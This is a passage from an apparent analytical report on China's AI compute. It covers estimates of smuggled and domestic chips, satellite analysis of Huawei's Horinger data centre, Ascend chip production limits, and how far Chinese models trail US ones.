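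Those 1.5 million H20s are equivalent to only 224,000 H100s, but that figure understates their capacity to run models for users, a task at which Zakaria judges the H20 arguably better than the H100. China's computing capacity would therefore look larger if measured by how many users it could serve than by how large a model it could train.

Chinese-made chips are the largest source inside the country. Huawei accounts for more than three-quarters of Zakaria's total of 904,000, and Alibaba, Cambricon, Hygon and Baidu account for most of the rest. That total is already out of date because it includes only 650,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips. Epoch AI now estimates that 907,000 had been sold by the end of March 2026, which would raise the domestic total to about 1.1 million. Both totals are based on advertised speeds, and outsiders have done little testing of how close Chinese chips come to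 those speeds in practice.

*Diversion and resale* puts smuggled chips at 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch AI reached this number from two directions:

- The first method adds up public allegations of chips that left legitimate sellers and headed for China, a total of about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It makes a deduction for false allegations and for chips that never arrived, then scales the result up for cases that nobody caught. The median is 530,000.
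- The second multiplies the number of dealers in China's grey market by the amount each seems to sell, and adds an allowance for companies that arrange their own smuggling. The median is 700,000.

Both methods have serious weaknesses. Two cases, one involving employees of the server maker Supermicro and the other a Singaporean cloud company called Megaspeed, account for nearly nine-tenths of the allegedly smuggled chips, and courts have not yet tested most of the allegations. The first method also depends on what share of smuggling becomes known. Epoch AI uses a central value of 25%, based partly on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud, but allows a range of 10% to 80%.

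One new case can change these estimates a lot. Zakaria's figure for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 H100-equivalents when the Supermicro case became public. It is still well below Epoch AI's 480,000, mainly because Epoch AI assumes that more of the smuggled chips were from Nvidia's newest generation.

Trade records offer a partial check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. At the price per H100-equivalent in the Supermicro case, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents. Malaysia is only one of several routes, so this figure is consistent with a total in the hundreds of thousands but can't be used to determine where in that range the total falls.

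The estimate for capacity rented abroad is the least certain. Cloud companies do not publish how much they rent to Chinese customers, and the four largest American ones did not answer when Zakaria asked. The table's figure of one million H100-equivalents is based on known projects in Southeast Asia and elsewhere, scaled up to account for undiscovered ones. The largest known project is a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that Oracle provides for ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* gives a possible range of 670,000 to 9 million. The upper bound assumes that Chinese companies could be renting nearly all the capacity American clouds have left after serving American AI laboratories.

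Distance doesn't seem to make these sites unsuitable for large training runs, although Zakaria argues that it does. The chips in a training run need fast links to each other but not to the engineers, who can work in Beijing while all the chips are in one building in Johor. Chinese restrictions on sending user data abroad are probably a bigger obstacle. Rented capacity is also less secure than chips already in Inner Mongolia, because the owner or the US government can cut it off.

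### What happened to the H200s in 2026?

According to one forecast, China would acquire computing equal to about 320,000 Nvidia B300 chips in 2026, with a 90% range from 150,000 to 600,000. A B300 counts as about 2.5 H100s, so 320,000 of them equal about 800,000 H100s, enough to train about six models the size of xAI's Grok 4 at once. The forecast excluded rented capacity. About 60% of the total would be Nvidia H200s imported under licence, and about 25% would be Huawei chips made in China. The rest would be smuggled chips and Huawei chips made illegally abroad.

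The H200s did not reach China, at least in the first part of the year. According to AI Central, the Chinese government told customs officers to block the H200 just after the US government cleared its sale. It also told companies to buy Nvidia chips only for overseas operations, while the US licences required the chips to stay in China, so a buyer could not obey both governments. The US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, confirmed in April that Nvidia had earned nothing from H200 sales to China.

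If deliveries stayed at zero for the rest of 2026, the forecast would fall by about 480,000 H100-equivalents, its largest component, to about 320,000. Domestic production may have made up some of the loss. Zakaria's count of Huawei's 910C differs from Epoch AI's count to the end of March by nearly 200,000 H100-equivalents, as much as was forecast for Huawei for the whole year. Part of that difference could be a revision of earlier quarters.

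The official total is hard to reconcile with these figures. It grew by about 1,540 exaflop/s in the year to September 2026, equal to the 16-bit speed of 1.55 million H100s. That is slightly more than the top of the forecast's range, even with the H200s included. Some of the growth must come from chips that companies bought in 2025 and switched on later, and other Chinese chipmakers may have sold much more than outsiders know. But local officials have good reasons to report high numbers, and the outside estimates would have to be badly wrong for the whole increase to be usable AI hardware.

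### Horinger, from above

Researchers can use satellite images to check individual sites without relying on officials or sales figures. Huawei's campus at Horinger, near Hohhot in Inner Mongolia, is one of the largest AI data centres in China. Builders began clearing land there in October 2023, the same month as the state computing plan. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates that the campus had 81,000 H100-equivalents in operation by November 2026, with a 90% range from 36,000 to 141,000.

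The method works because the equipment that removes the chips' heat is usually visible on or around the building. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes a statistical model, fitted to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, that predicts how much heat a unit can remove from its type, its size and the number and width of its fans. The IT power then follows:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units / cooling overhead

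The overhead allows for heat from power supplies and lighting. At a Google site in Omaha, analysts calculated a capacity of 210.5 megawatts from seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each, almost exactly the figure in a permit document. Misreading the equipment can cause errors. Analysts once mistook the condensers on a Microsoft building in Wisconsin for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of its size. Epoch AI now expects 80% of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

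Horinger has three zones of nearly identical three-storey buildings. Cottier and Bye left out the buildings in the north zone, which have few or no cooling towers and so probably hold ordinary servers. Four buildings in the other two zones have dense cooling, enough for 286 megawatts. Three of the four show signs of being in use. One image shows water vapour above a cooling tower, and others show coloured "ghosts" on the fans, which appear because the fans move while the satellite records one colour after another.

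Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* page puts the site's current power at 170 megawatts. This figure covers only the three working buildings and assumes that about 76% of their racks are occupied, the rate reported for the surrounding district. The page estimates the number of chips from the power figure by assuming that Huawei fills each building with the chips it was selling about four months earlier, which gives 105,000 of the 910C and 8,000 of the older 910B.

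| | Horinger | Colossus 2 (Memphis, Tennessee) |
|---|---|---|
| H100-equivalents | 81,000 | 1,112,000 |
| IT power | 170 MW | 946 MW |
| H100-equivalents per megawatt | about 480 | about 1,180 |
| Estimated capital cost | $6.4 billion | $35.8 billion |

Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in the United States, is the largest AI data centre in the world. Horinger has about 7% of its computing capacity but 18% of its power, because Colossus 2 uses Nvidia's newest chips, which do about two and a half times as much arithmetic per megawatt. Cheap electricity in Inner Mongolia makes up for some of Horinger's lower efficiency. The figures for the American site come from Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* page.

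Epoch AI calculated the $6.4 billion by multiplying the site's IT power by $38 billion per gigawatt, the same rate it uses for every site, so the figure isn't evidence of what Huawei spent. About two-thirds of that rate is for servers and networks, and Huawei gets its own chips at cost. Under this formula, Horinger appears more than twice as expensive per H100-equivalent as Colossus 2, which may or may not be true.

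The fourth building should open around the end of December 2026, and a fifth is under construction and due in early 2028. The site would then have 141,000 H100-equivalents, while Epoch AI expects Colossus 2 to have 1.8 million a year earlier. Of the other Chinese sites that Cottier and Bye examined closely, only Huawei's at Wuhu and one run by the company VNET in Inner Mongolia are likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. Cottier and Bye could have missed some sites, and economists at the Federal Reserve (2026) treat Epoch AI's data on Chinese clusters as a lower bound. Still, all the Ascend 910B and 910C chips that Huawei had sold by the end of March 2026 would together fall short of Colossus 2's capacity. A site of that size would also be hard to hide because it would need a lot of visible cooling.

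### Who pays, and how much stands idle?

Direct state spending on "East Data, West Computing" is smaller than the programme's size suggests. *China's 1,243-Mile AI Supercomputer*, an article by the data-centre contractor Introl, puts investment up to August 2024 at $6.1 billion of public money and about $28 billion in total. The total is less than the estimated cost of Colossus 2.

Companies spend more. Chinese customers paid almost $18 billion for H20s in little more than a year. Alibaba said in February 2025 it would invest at least 380 billion yuan, about $52 billion, in cloud and AI infrastructure over three years. ByteDance and Tencent also pay for capacity abroad, much of it rented, so this spending may not appear in capital spending figures. At the 2024 price that Epoch AI assumes for Anthropic, renting a million H100-equivalents around the clock would cost over $17 billion a year.

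Provinces publish their own totals, whose details can be hard to believe. Guizhou invested 22 billion yuan, about $3.1 billion, in computing facilities in 2025 and nearly tripled its capacity to 150 exaflop/s, according to China Daily (2026). If the province counts in 16-bit arithmetic, it added the equivalent of about 100,000 H100s at $31,000 each, including buildings. That is slightly less than Colossus 2 cost per H100 equivalent, and a little over a third of what Chinese customers paid for the same 16-bit capacity in H20s. Either the investment figure omits many chips that tenants bought, or the capacity figure is overstated.

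Government incentives help explain why some of this capacity is idle. The central government has encouraged cities to build somewhat ahead of demand, and more than 30 are developing AI computing centres. Tao reports that Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia offer large sites up to half off their electricity if they use Chinese chips. New guidelines require any data centre with state support to use only Chinese chips, even if this means replacing foreign chips in projects already under way. A city can therefore have a subsidised data centre that has no customers yet and is filled with chips that many developers find harder to use.

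By the middle of 2025 the industry already had doubts. ChinAI's *China's Compute Year in Review* translates a Chinese trade review of 2025 whose title uses the words "frenzy" and "growing pains". The industry ministry put rack utilisation at 71.4% in June 2026, so more than a quarter of the country's data-centre racks were not in use. That rate covers ordinary data centres as well as AI ones, and a rack can be in use while its chips do very little, so the share of AI computing that is idle could be much higher.

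The government's remedy is a national platform that finds spare capacity and sends work to it. At the end of 2025 the platform could monitor 857 exaflop/s but had only 96 exaflop/s available to assign (高, 2025, *我国建成高质量数据集超10万个,规模超890PB*). Those 96 exaflop/s were about 6% of the official total. By March 2026 the platform had connected 1,370 exaflop/s. Spare chips scattered over dozens of cities are of little use for training a frontier model, but they can be used to answer users' requests, and Chinese planners expect such requests to take up 85% of the country's AI computing by 2030.

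## Can Chinese chips replace Nvidia's?

Chinese chips can already do much of the work of running AI models for users, but they are a poor substitute for Nvidia's in training those models, and China cannot make nearly enough of them. Huawei, a telecoms equipment company, designs the country's leading AI chips under the name Ascend. Epoch AI projects that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much computing capacity as Nvidia in 2026.

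### What makes an AI chip fast

An AI chip is a package containing several pieces of silicon. One or more logic dies do the arithmetic, and stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside them supply the data. They all sit on an interposer, a base layer that carries thousands of tiny wires. A designer can make the package faster by fitting more transistors into each square millimetre, enlarging the logic dies or adding more of them, and these gains multiply.

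Transistor density is Huawei's most persistent problem. SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre with its best mass-production process. Taiwan's TSMC fits about 224 million with the process it uses for Nvidia's new Rubin chips. TSMC prints the finest layers with extreme-ultraviolet machines. Export controls keep these out of China, so SMIC uses older machines and has to expose some layers several times, which slows production and raises costs. Yu Chengdong, a senior Huawei executive, said in September 2026 that Chinese extreme-ultraviolet machines were still in development, according to Huxiu's *华为AI芯片，不够卖了* (2026). Epoch AI expects SMIC to stay at roughly half of TSMC's density until at least 2030.

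Larger dies hold more transistors, but they are also more likely to contain a defect. If defects fall at random across a silicon wafer, then:

share of good dies ≈ e^(−defects per mm² × die area in mm²)

Epoch AI gives the example of a 137 mm² Huawei phone chip. If 70% of those chips work, the same defect rate would leave only 12% of 800 mm² dies working. By the same calculation, 18% of the 665 mm² dies in Huawei's 2025 AI chip, the Ascend 910C, would work, and 35% of the 400 mm² dies in its successor, the Ascend 950. The 70% is only an assumption, but at these rates SMIC would get about twice as much usable silicon from each wafer with the 400 mm² dies as with the 665 mm² ones, which is probably why Huawei chose smaller dies when it moved from TSMC to SMIC.

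Packaging lets a designer get around the size limit for a single die, which is about 850 mm². Nvidia's Blackwell chips join two dies of nearly that size with eight stacks of memory. But each added part can fail during assembly, and a failed package wastes all the good silicon in it. Chinese companies have decades of experience in packaging, so Huawei is better placed here than in printing transistors.

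Software determines how much of a chip's theoretical speed developers get. In one test on identical Nvidia racks, switching the program that serves the model raised output almost fivefold. Nvidia's programming platform, CUDA, has benefited from years of use by the largest AI laboratories, while Huawei's equivalent, CANN, is much less mature. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips but could not complete a training run, even with help from Huawei engineers, and went back to Nvidia.

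Software for Chinese chips is improving. Unlike earlier Ascends, Huawei's Ascend 950 supports the way of organising parallel work that CUDA relies on. On 30 September 2026 DeepSeek published tools that let developers use one Python interface for both Nvidia and Huawei chips, though Huxiu points out that moving a whole model still takes a lot of tuning and testing. The other Chinese chipmakers each have their own software, and China Daily's *Supernodes emerging as new standard for computing power* (2026) reports a complaint from a senior executive at one of them, Moore Threads, that adapting to every vendor's tools costs developers too much.

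### Two versions of the Ascend 950

Huawei's main AI chip for 2026 comes in two versions with the same logic dies and different memory. The 950PR has slower memory, probably similar to the kind used in phones and laptops, which Chinese factories can make in quantity. Huawei designed it for "prefill", the processing of a user's text, where memory speed matters less. The scarce high-bandwidth memory (HBM) goes into the 950DT, which is meant for training and for writing answers.

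| Chip | H100-equivalents | Memory | Memory speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910C | 0.8 | 128 GB | 3.2 TB/s |
| Ascend 950PR | 0.5 | 128 GB | 1.6 TB/s |
| Ascend 950DT | 0.5 | 96 or 144 GB | 4 TB/s |
| Nvidia B300 | about 2.5 | 288 GB | 8 TB/s |

The 950 is worth fewer H100-equivalents than the older 910C, mainly because its logic dies are 40% smaller. It partly compensates by supporting 8-bit and 4-bit number formats directly. Nvidia's lead over it is about fivefold in 8-bit arithmetic, nearly sevenfold in 4-bit arithmetic and only twofold in memory speed.

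A lower price could in principle make up for the difference. Epoch AI assumed that a 950DT would cost about $20,000, which would give it the same memory speed per dollar as a B300 at $40,000. But by September 2026 sellers were asking more than 250,000 yuan (about $35,000), after prices rose 20–50% in two months, according to Reuters reporting relayed by Huxiu. More expensive HBM was one cause of the increase. At $35,000, the 950DT offers a little over half as much memory speed per dollar as the B300, and about a sixth as much 4-bit arithmetic per dollar.

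### Counting the output of 2026

A company's output of computing capacity is the number of chips it makes multiplied by the speed of each. Epoch AI estimated Huawei's 2026 production from the number of chips each source of memory could support. The last two columns below are calculated using the speeds in the previous table.

| Chip | Source of memory | Chips | H100-equivalents each | Total H100-equivalents |
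|---|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 0.5 | 379,000 |
| 910C | Stockpiled and smuggled foreign HBM | 430,000 | 0.8 | 340,000 |
| 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 0.5 | 121,000 |
| 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 0.5 | 40,000 |
| *Huawei* | | 1.5 million | 0.59 | 880,000 |
| *Nvidia* | | 5.9 million | 3.9 | 23 million |

Nvidia makes about 3.9 times as many chips as Huawei, and its average chip is about 6.6 times as fast, so Huawei produces 3.8% as much computing capacity. If Huawei made as many chips as Nvidia but didn't make them faster, it would still produce just 15% as much.

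The estimate is uncertain, but even at the extremes of Epoch AI's confidence intervals, Huawei's share reaches only 6%. The Wall Street Journal has reported that Huawei itself expects to ship 1.5 million chips, though its plans may be optimistic. The weakest input to Epoch AI's estimate is the amount of smuggled memory, which it inferred from unusual jumps in the revenue of two distributors of Samsung products. Huawei's 880,000 is also more than four times an earlier forecast for its Chinese-made chips in 2026, which may help explain why China's official computing total has grown so fast.

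The choice of unit matters somewhat more. Measured by memory speed, the same 1.5 million chips equal about 1.15 million H100s, or roughly 5% of Nvidia's output. Memory speed is a fairer measure of chips' capacity to generate answers for users. For training, the 3.8% figure probably overstates Huawei's capacity, because it is calculated as if developers could use as much of an Ascend's theoretical speed as of an Nvidia chip's.

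### Why memory is the tightest limit

Huawei built many of its 2024 and 2025 chips from foreign parts. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi et al., 2025) found that the company obtained more than 2.9 million logic dies from TSMC in violation of export controls. Chinese companies also acquired 13 million stacks of HBM. Samsung shipped 7 million of these in the month between the US announcing controls on HBM in December 2024 and enforcing them. Each Huawei 910C needs eight stacks, so the stockpile was enough for about 1.6 million chips. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026.

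The main Chinese replacement for foreign HBM suppliers is CXMT, the country's largest memory maker. HBM is hard to produce because manufacturers must thin ordinary memory dies, drill vertical connections through them and bond eight or more into a stack. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues predicted that CXMT would make about 2 million stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000–300,000 910C chips. They thought Chinese factories could produce the logic dies for more than 5 million 910Cs if there were enough memory. Epoch AI's later figure of 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM is close to their forecast.

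Patel and colleagues also predicted that Huawei would make fewer than a million chips in 2026 without more foreign HBM. They judged slower memory unsuitable for leading models, but Huawei used it in the 950PR, which accounts for half the chips it is expected to make in 2026. Patel and colleagues may also have been too confident about the supply of logic dies. Yu said that China's advanced chip factories cannot yet meet the combined demand from AI and phones, so even with more memory, Huawei would probably run short of logic dies well before it reached 5 million chips.

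CXMT is expanding quickly. Analysts expect it to start 30,000 wafers a month for HBM by the end of 2026 and 100,000 by the end of 2028, up from 5,000 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI compared Nvidia's output with what Huawei could make using only Chinese HBM, and split the gap into two parts:

| Nvidia's advantage | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Usable HBM | 73 times | 11 times |
| Computing capacity per gigabyte of HBM | 2.7 times | 9 times |
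| *Total output* | about 200 times | about 100 times |

In 2026 most of the gap between Huawei and Nvidia comes from the amount of memory each has. By 2028 CXMT's expansion would close much of the memory gap, but Nvidia would have moved to chips that do far more arithmetic per gigabyte. Slow logic would then hold Huawei back almost as much as scarce memory. Huawei would make about 1 million H100-equivalents a year with Chinese HBM, while Nvidia would make nearly 100 million.

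This comparison leaves out chips with slower memory, like the 950PR, so Huawei's total output could be considerably higher if it keeps making them. Even if China smuggled in ten times as much HBM as it made in 2028, at a cost of over $40 billion, Huawei's output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's. Under an optimistic scenario for Chinese memory production, Huawei would make 12–18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, less than a fifth of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028.

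### Joining many weak chips

Huawei also tries to make up for weak chips by linking more of them into supernodes, groups of chips with connections so fast that software can treat each group much like one machine. Nvidia's standard group has 72 chips in one rack. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 joins 384 of its 910C chips across 16 racks. The Atlas 950, planned for the end of 2026, will join 8,192 chips in 128 racks covering about 1,000 square metres, according to Digital Watch's *Huawei unveils roadmap for next-generation AI super pods*.

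Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 has the arithmetic speed of about 300 H100s, compared with 180 for a rack of 72 B300s, and more than twice the rack's memory. Its larger group of chips suits mixture-of-experts models such as K2 Horizon, because each chip can hold fewer of the model's sub-networks. The messages between chips are mostly very short, so Huawei's slower links matter less than they would for other work.

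The Atlas 950 is harder to assess. All 72 chips in an Nvidia rack can send data to each other at full speed at the same time, and so can the 384 in a CloudMatrix, though its links are slower. Such a network would be too expensive for the Atlas 950's 8,192 chips, so Huawei groups them into racks of 64 and eight pods of 1,024. Data for a distant chip has to pass through shared links that may be congested. Huawei has not published how much data can cross from one half of the machine to the other, so outsiders cannot tell how well it would handle a large training run.

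Linking weak chips together also uses a lot of electricity. Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, estimates that 42 CloudMatrix machines would draw about 23 megawatts, or 550 kilowatts each. That is about 1.8 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, more than twice the figure for a 140-kilowatt rack of B300s. China has plenty of generating capacity, so this is more of an expense than an obstacle. The 950DT is much more efficient than the 910C, and Cunningham expects it to use about as much energy per generated token as Nvidia's B300.

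Reliability is a more serious problem for training, because one failed chip can stop thousands of others while engineers replace it and go back to a saved copy of the model. It takes about five 950s to match the 8-bit speed of one B300, so even if the chips were equally reliable, Huawei's customers would see about five times as many failures for the same computing speed. Optical links between racks add parts that can break. Huawei's design for its next supernode cuts the optical modules from 48,000 to 5,500 by moving them closer to the chips, which also saves more than 550 kilowatts.

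### Faster chips in 2027, stacked chips in 2030

In September 2026, Huawei brought forward the release of its next training chip, the Ascend 960DT, by three quarters. It should now arrive in the first quarter of 2027, and the 960PR in the third. ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти* (2026) gives the 960DT's memory bandwidth as 9.6 TB/s, which is 2.4 times that of the 950DT and slightly more than that of Nvidia's B300.

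Shilov (2026) reports in *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap, pulls in next-generation Ascend NPUs* that the 960PR will also have twice the 4-bit speed Huawei had led people to expect. Huawei had planned to double speed with each generation, so the new figure should be about 8 petaflop/s. Nvidia's B300 reaches 13.5 petaflop/s and its Rubin 35.

*How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) accounts for the faster schedule and still projects that Huawei will stay about four years behind until 2030. Huawei's plan now implies a sevenfold gain over two generations, to about 14 petaflop/s in 2028, which would roughly match Nvidia's B300 from 2025. But much of the gain comes from redesigning the chips for low-precision numbers, so developers who need 8-bit or 16-bit arithmetic would benefit less. SMIC's next process is only about 20% denser, so Huawei also has to put more or larger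 dies in each package, which carries the yield risks described above.

Huawei's long-term plan for getting past SMIC's limits is LogicFolding, which stacks one logic die on another and joins them through dense copper contacts. Two layers hold up to twice as many transistors in the same area, and signals can take a short vertical path instead of a long horizontal one. Huawei is starting with phone chips, and reports that folding part of its 2026 Kirin chip raised the density from 155 million to 238 million transistors per square millimetre. The first AI chip to use the method, the Ascend 990, should follow in 2030.

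Stacking is much harder for large AI chips than for phone chips. Both dies must work for the stack to work, so at the defect rate used earlier, bonding untested dies in pairs would give a working stack about half the time for the phone chip and less than 2% of the time for 800 mm² dies. Manufacturers can test the dies first and bond only good ones, but they still lose some stacks to bonding errors. Heat is also a bigger problem, because an AI chip gives off hundreds of watts and a phone chip about ten. China can still import most of the bonding machines, though. Nvidia reportedly plans to stack logic in 2028, two years before Huawei, using TSMC dies that are already about twice as dense.

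### Outselling Nvidia in China

Huawei could replace Nvidia in China without matching its worldwide output. Eric Xu (Xu Zhijun), one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, said in September 2026 that sales of its Ascend chips in China had probably passed Nvidia's, based on the data Huawei could collect. By then, Huawei had installed more than 1,000 supernodes built from Ascend 910C chips. If each supernode has 384 chips, the total is more than 384,000.

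There are good reasons to think this lead will grow. Buyers who cannot count on Nvidia have a reason to assign engineers to Ascend software, and every problem those engineers solve makes it easier for the next customer to switch. Most Chinese computing will go to running models, which is what Huawei's chips do best. Cunningham estimates that a B300 serves users only about three times as fast as a 950DT. Smaller Chinese companies are adding to the supply. Iluvatar CoreX says its latest chip beats Nvidia's H200 on selected measures, according to DIGITIMES's *China's Nvidia H200 challengers look beyond GPU power* (2026). The company has reportedly doubled its shipments to ByteDance to 100,000 chips this year. Morgan Stanley expects Chinese suppliers to meet about 86% of a $67 billion home market by 2030, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China's AI chip crown in 2026*.

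Nvidia was easy to pass in China in 2026, however, because it sold little there. After a slow start, its H200 shipments to China brought in less than 1% of its $89 billion data-centre revenue in the quarter to July, or under $0.9 billion. Morgan Stanley's forecast implies Chinese sales of about $58 billion in the whole of 2030, less than Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the July 2026 quarter alone.

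Huawei executive Xu said that supply was far short of what Chinese customers wanted and urged suppliers to produce more and faster. The 910C had sold out by August, and *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China* (Liang, 2026) reports that Chinese chips still could not fully replace the H200. *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026) reports that Huawei has postponed its wider rollout abroad because of the shortage.

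Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 may be too high. Xu said in the autumn that only small numbers of the 950PR had reached the market, but the estimate includes 750,000 for the year. Supernodes with the 950DT were still in testing, with volume deliveries due at the end of 2026 or early in 2027. If all the 950DTs were delayed until 2027, Huawei's output for 2026 would fall from the estimated 880,000 H100-equivalents to about 720,000, or 3.1% of Nvidia's. And 380,000 of the 880,000 depend on foreign HBM that Huawei may not be able to replace.

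### Training without Nvidia

The best evidence that Chinese chips can train large models comes from Meituan, a food-delivery and local-services company. In 2026 it announced that it had trained LongCat 2.0, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, on more than 50,000 Chinese chips. The model uses only about 48 billion parameters for each token and was trained on more than 35 trillion tokens. By the usual estimate of six FLOP per active parameter per token, training took about 1.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 2.6 times as much as Falcon 180B.

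Meituan did not name the chips but disclosed that each had less than 80 gigabytes of memory. That rules out the 910C and the 950, and Cunningham concludes that they were probably Huawei's older 910B or something similar. If so, the run would have taken about 33 days. At 40% of peak speed, 50,000 H100s could do the same arithmetic in about six days, not counting stoppages.

Meituan's engineers did a lot of work to fit the model to the hardware. They divided the training across the chips in six ways and arranged the machines in tightly linked groups, which raised throughput by about 30%. They report finishing the run without ever having to restore an earlier copy of the model because its error had jumped. This is a much better result than DeepSeek's failure with R2 and shows that Chinese chips can complete a very large run. But LongCat performs about as well as Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite,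 well below the best models, so it does not show that a laboratory can reach the frontier on Chinese chips.

DeepSeek's V4 is weaker evidence. Reuters reported that DeepSeek used Ascend chips for part of the training, but that could mean fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, which consist largely of running the model many times. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly told investors that the company had about 16,000 Huawei chips, equivalent to about 4,000 of Nvidia's latest. Cunningham finds that four-to-one ratio reasonable for running models, and thinks that many chips could handle DeepSeek's current traffic. For large training runs, the ratio is closer to eight or ten to one, because slow links and failures reduce performance more when all the chips have to stay synchronized.

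Moonshot's Kimi K3, which is closer to the frontier than LongCat, probably took a little over twice as much training compute. Cunningham estimates that 50,000 of the 950DT chips could complete a run of that size in about 49 days, with a range from 33 to 146, while the same number of B300s would need about five days. The final run may use a fifth or less of the total compute needed to develop such a model, so a laboratory would need 50,000–100,000 chips for much of a year. The roughly 320,000 950DTs expected from 2026 production could equip three to six such projects, but only if none were used to serve customers. DeepSeek and Moonshot still appear to reserve Nvidia chips for their most important training runs.

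## How have Chinese laboratories stayed close to the frontier with less computing?

In 2026 the best Chinese models were roughly four to eight months behind the best American ones, although their developers used much less computing to train them. Most of the evidence comes from DeepSeek, which grew out of a hedge fund in Hangzhou; Alibaba, which makes Qwen; and the Beijing start-up Moonshot, which makes Kimi. Better training methods explain a large part of their success, but American laboratories can use the same methods, so these don't fully explain why the gap is small. The other main possible explanations are training on American models' answers, renting chips abroad, and benchmarks that understate the gap.

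### Four to eight months

Epoch AI compares Chinese and US models on its capability index. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) ran its own tests on DeepSeek V4 Pro, DeepSeek's flagship model of April 2026. *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), gives estimates for cyberattack tasks only.

| Source | Comparison | Period | Gap in months |
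|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best Chinese and best US models | 2023 to 2025 | 7 on average, from 4 to 14 |
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight and best closed models | January to May 2026 | 4, or 6 by a stricter rule |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and US models | April 2026 | About 8 |
| AISI | Open-weight and closed models, cyberattacks only | July 2026 | 4 to 7 |

Comparing open-weight models with closed ones is almost the same as comparing Chinese models with American ones, because nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight and the American frontier models are closed.

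Epoch AI measures the gap on each day by taking the best Chinese score so far and finding the last date on which the best US score was no higher. Kimi K2.6, which Moonshot released on 20 April 2026, scores 151.6. The best US score passed that level on 18 November 2025, when Google released Gemini 3 Pro, which scores 153.5. Kimi K2.6 was therefore about five months behind at release, and the gap grew by a day every day until a better Chinese model appeared.

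The four-month figure for 2026 comes from a lenient test. Epoch AI repeatedly resampled the benchmark results and counted an open model as having caught up if it beat the older closed model in at least 5% of the samples. If the open model must score higher outright, the lag is six months. The average gap was 8 points. Epoch AI finds that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since reasoning models arrived in September 2024, so an 8-point gap would correspond to a lag of almost seven months.

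CAISI uses a method from school testing, which estimates the ability of each student and the difficulty of each exam question together. Models take the place of students:

probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^(difficulty − capability))

CAISI then rescales the results so that each additional 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds are about 12 times as high. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time. V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier.

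Moonshot has since released Kimi K3, in July 2026, and Kimi K3.1 Pro, in October. AISI found that K3.1 Pro did about as well on three new simulated networks as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic released in June. That is a lag of four months, or five if measured to November, when Moonshot published the weights. But K3.1 Pro trails the top closed models by 11 to 12 points on a broader measure, Artificial Analysis's general index, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026).

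### DeepSeek-V3 against Falcon 180B

DeepSeek-V3 came out in December 2024, fifteen months after Falcon 180B. It uses 37 billion parameters for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. Training compute is usually estimated at 6 FLOP per token for each parameter used, which gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for DeepSeek-V3 and 3.8 × 10²⁴ for Falcon.

V3 scores 133 on Epoch AI's index and Falcon 180B scores 107. Epoch AI periodically refits the index, which can move an old model's score by several points, but no refit would close this 26-point gap. The scores and compute estimates below all come from one version of the index, published in 2026.

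| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (US) | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 126 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 133 |
| DeepSeek-R1, updated | May 2025 | 4.0 × 10²⁴ | 142 |
| Grok 4 (US) | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 147 |
| GPT-5 (US) | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 150 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 146 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 148 |

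DeepSeek-V3.2 scored within a point of Grok 4 using less than 1% of the compute. Epoch AI labels its compute figures for Grok 4 and GPT-5 "speculative", so the exact ratios are unreliable, but the gap in compute would still be large if they were off by a factor of two or three.

A mixture-of-experts design probably saved the most computing. V3 has 671 billion parameters, but like K2 Horizon it sends each token through only a few of its sub-networks. Training an ordinary model of the same total size on the same text would have taken 18 times as much arithmetic. The real saving is smaller, because the ordinary model would have performed better.

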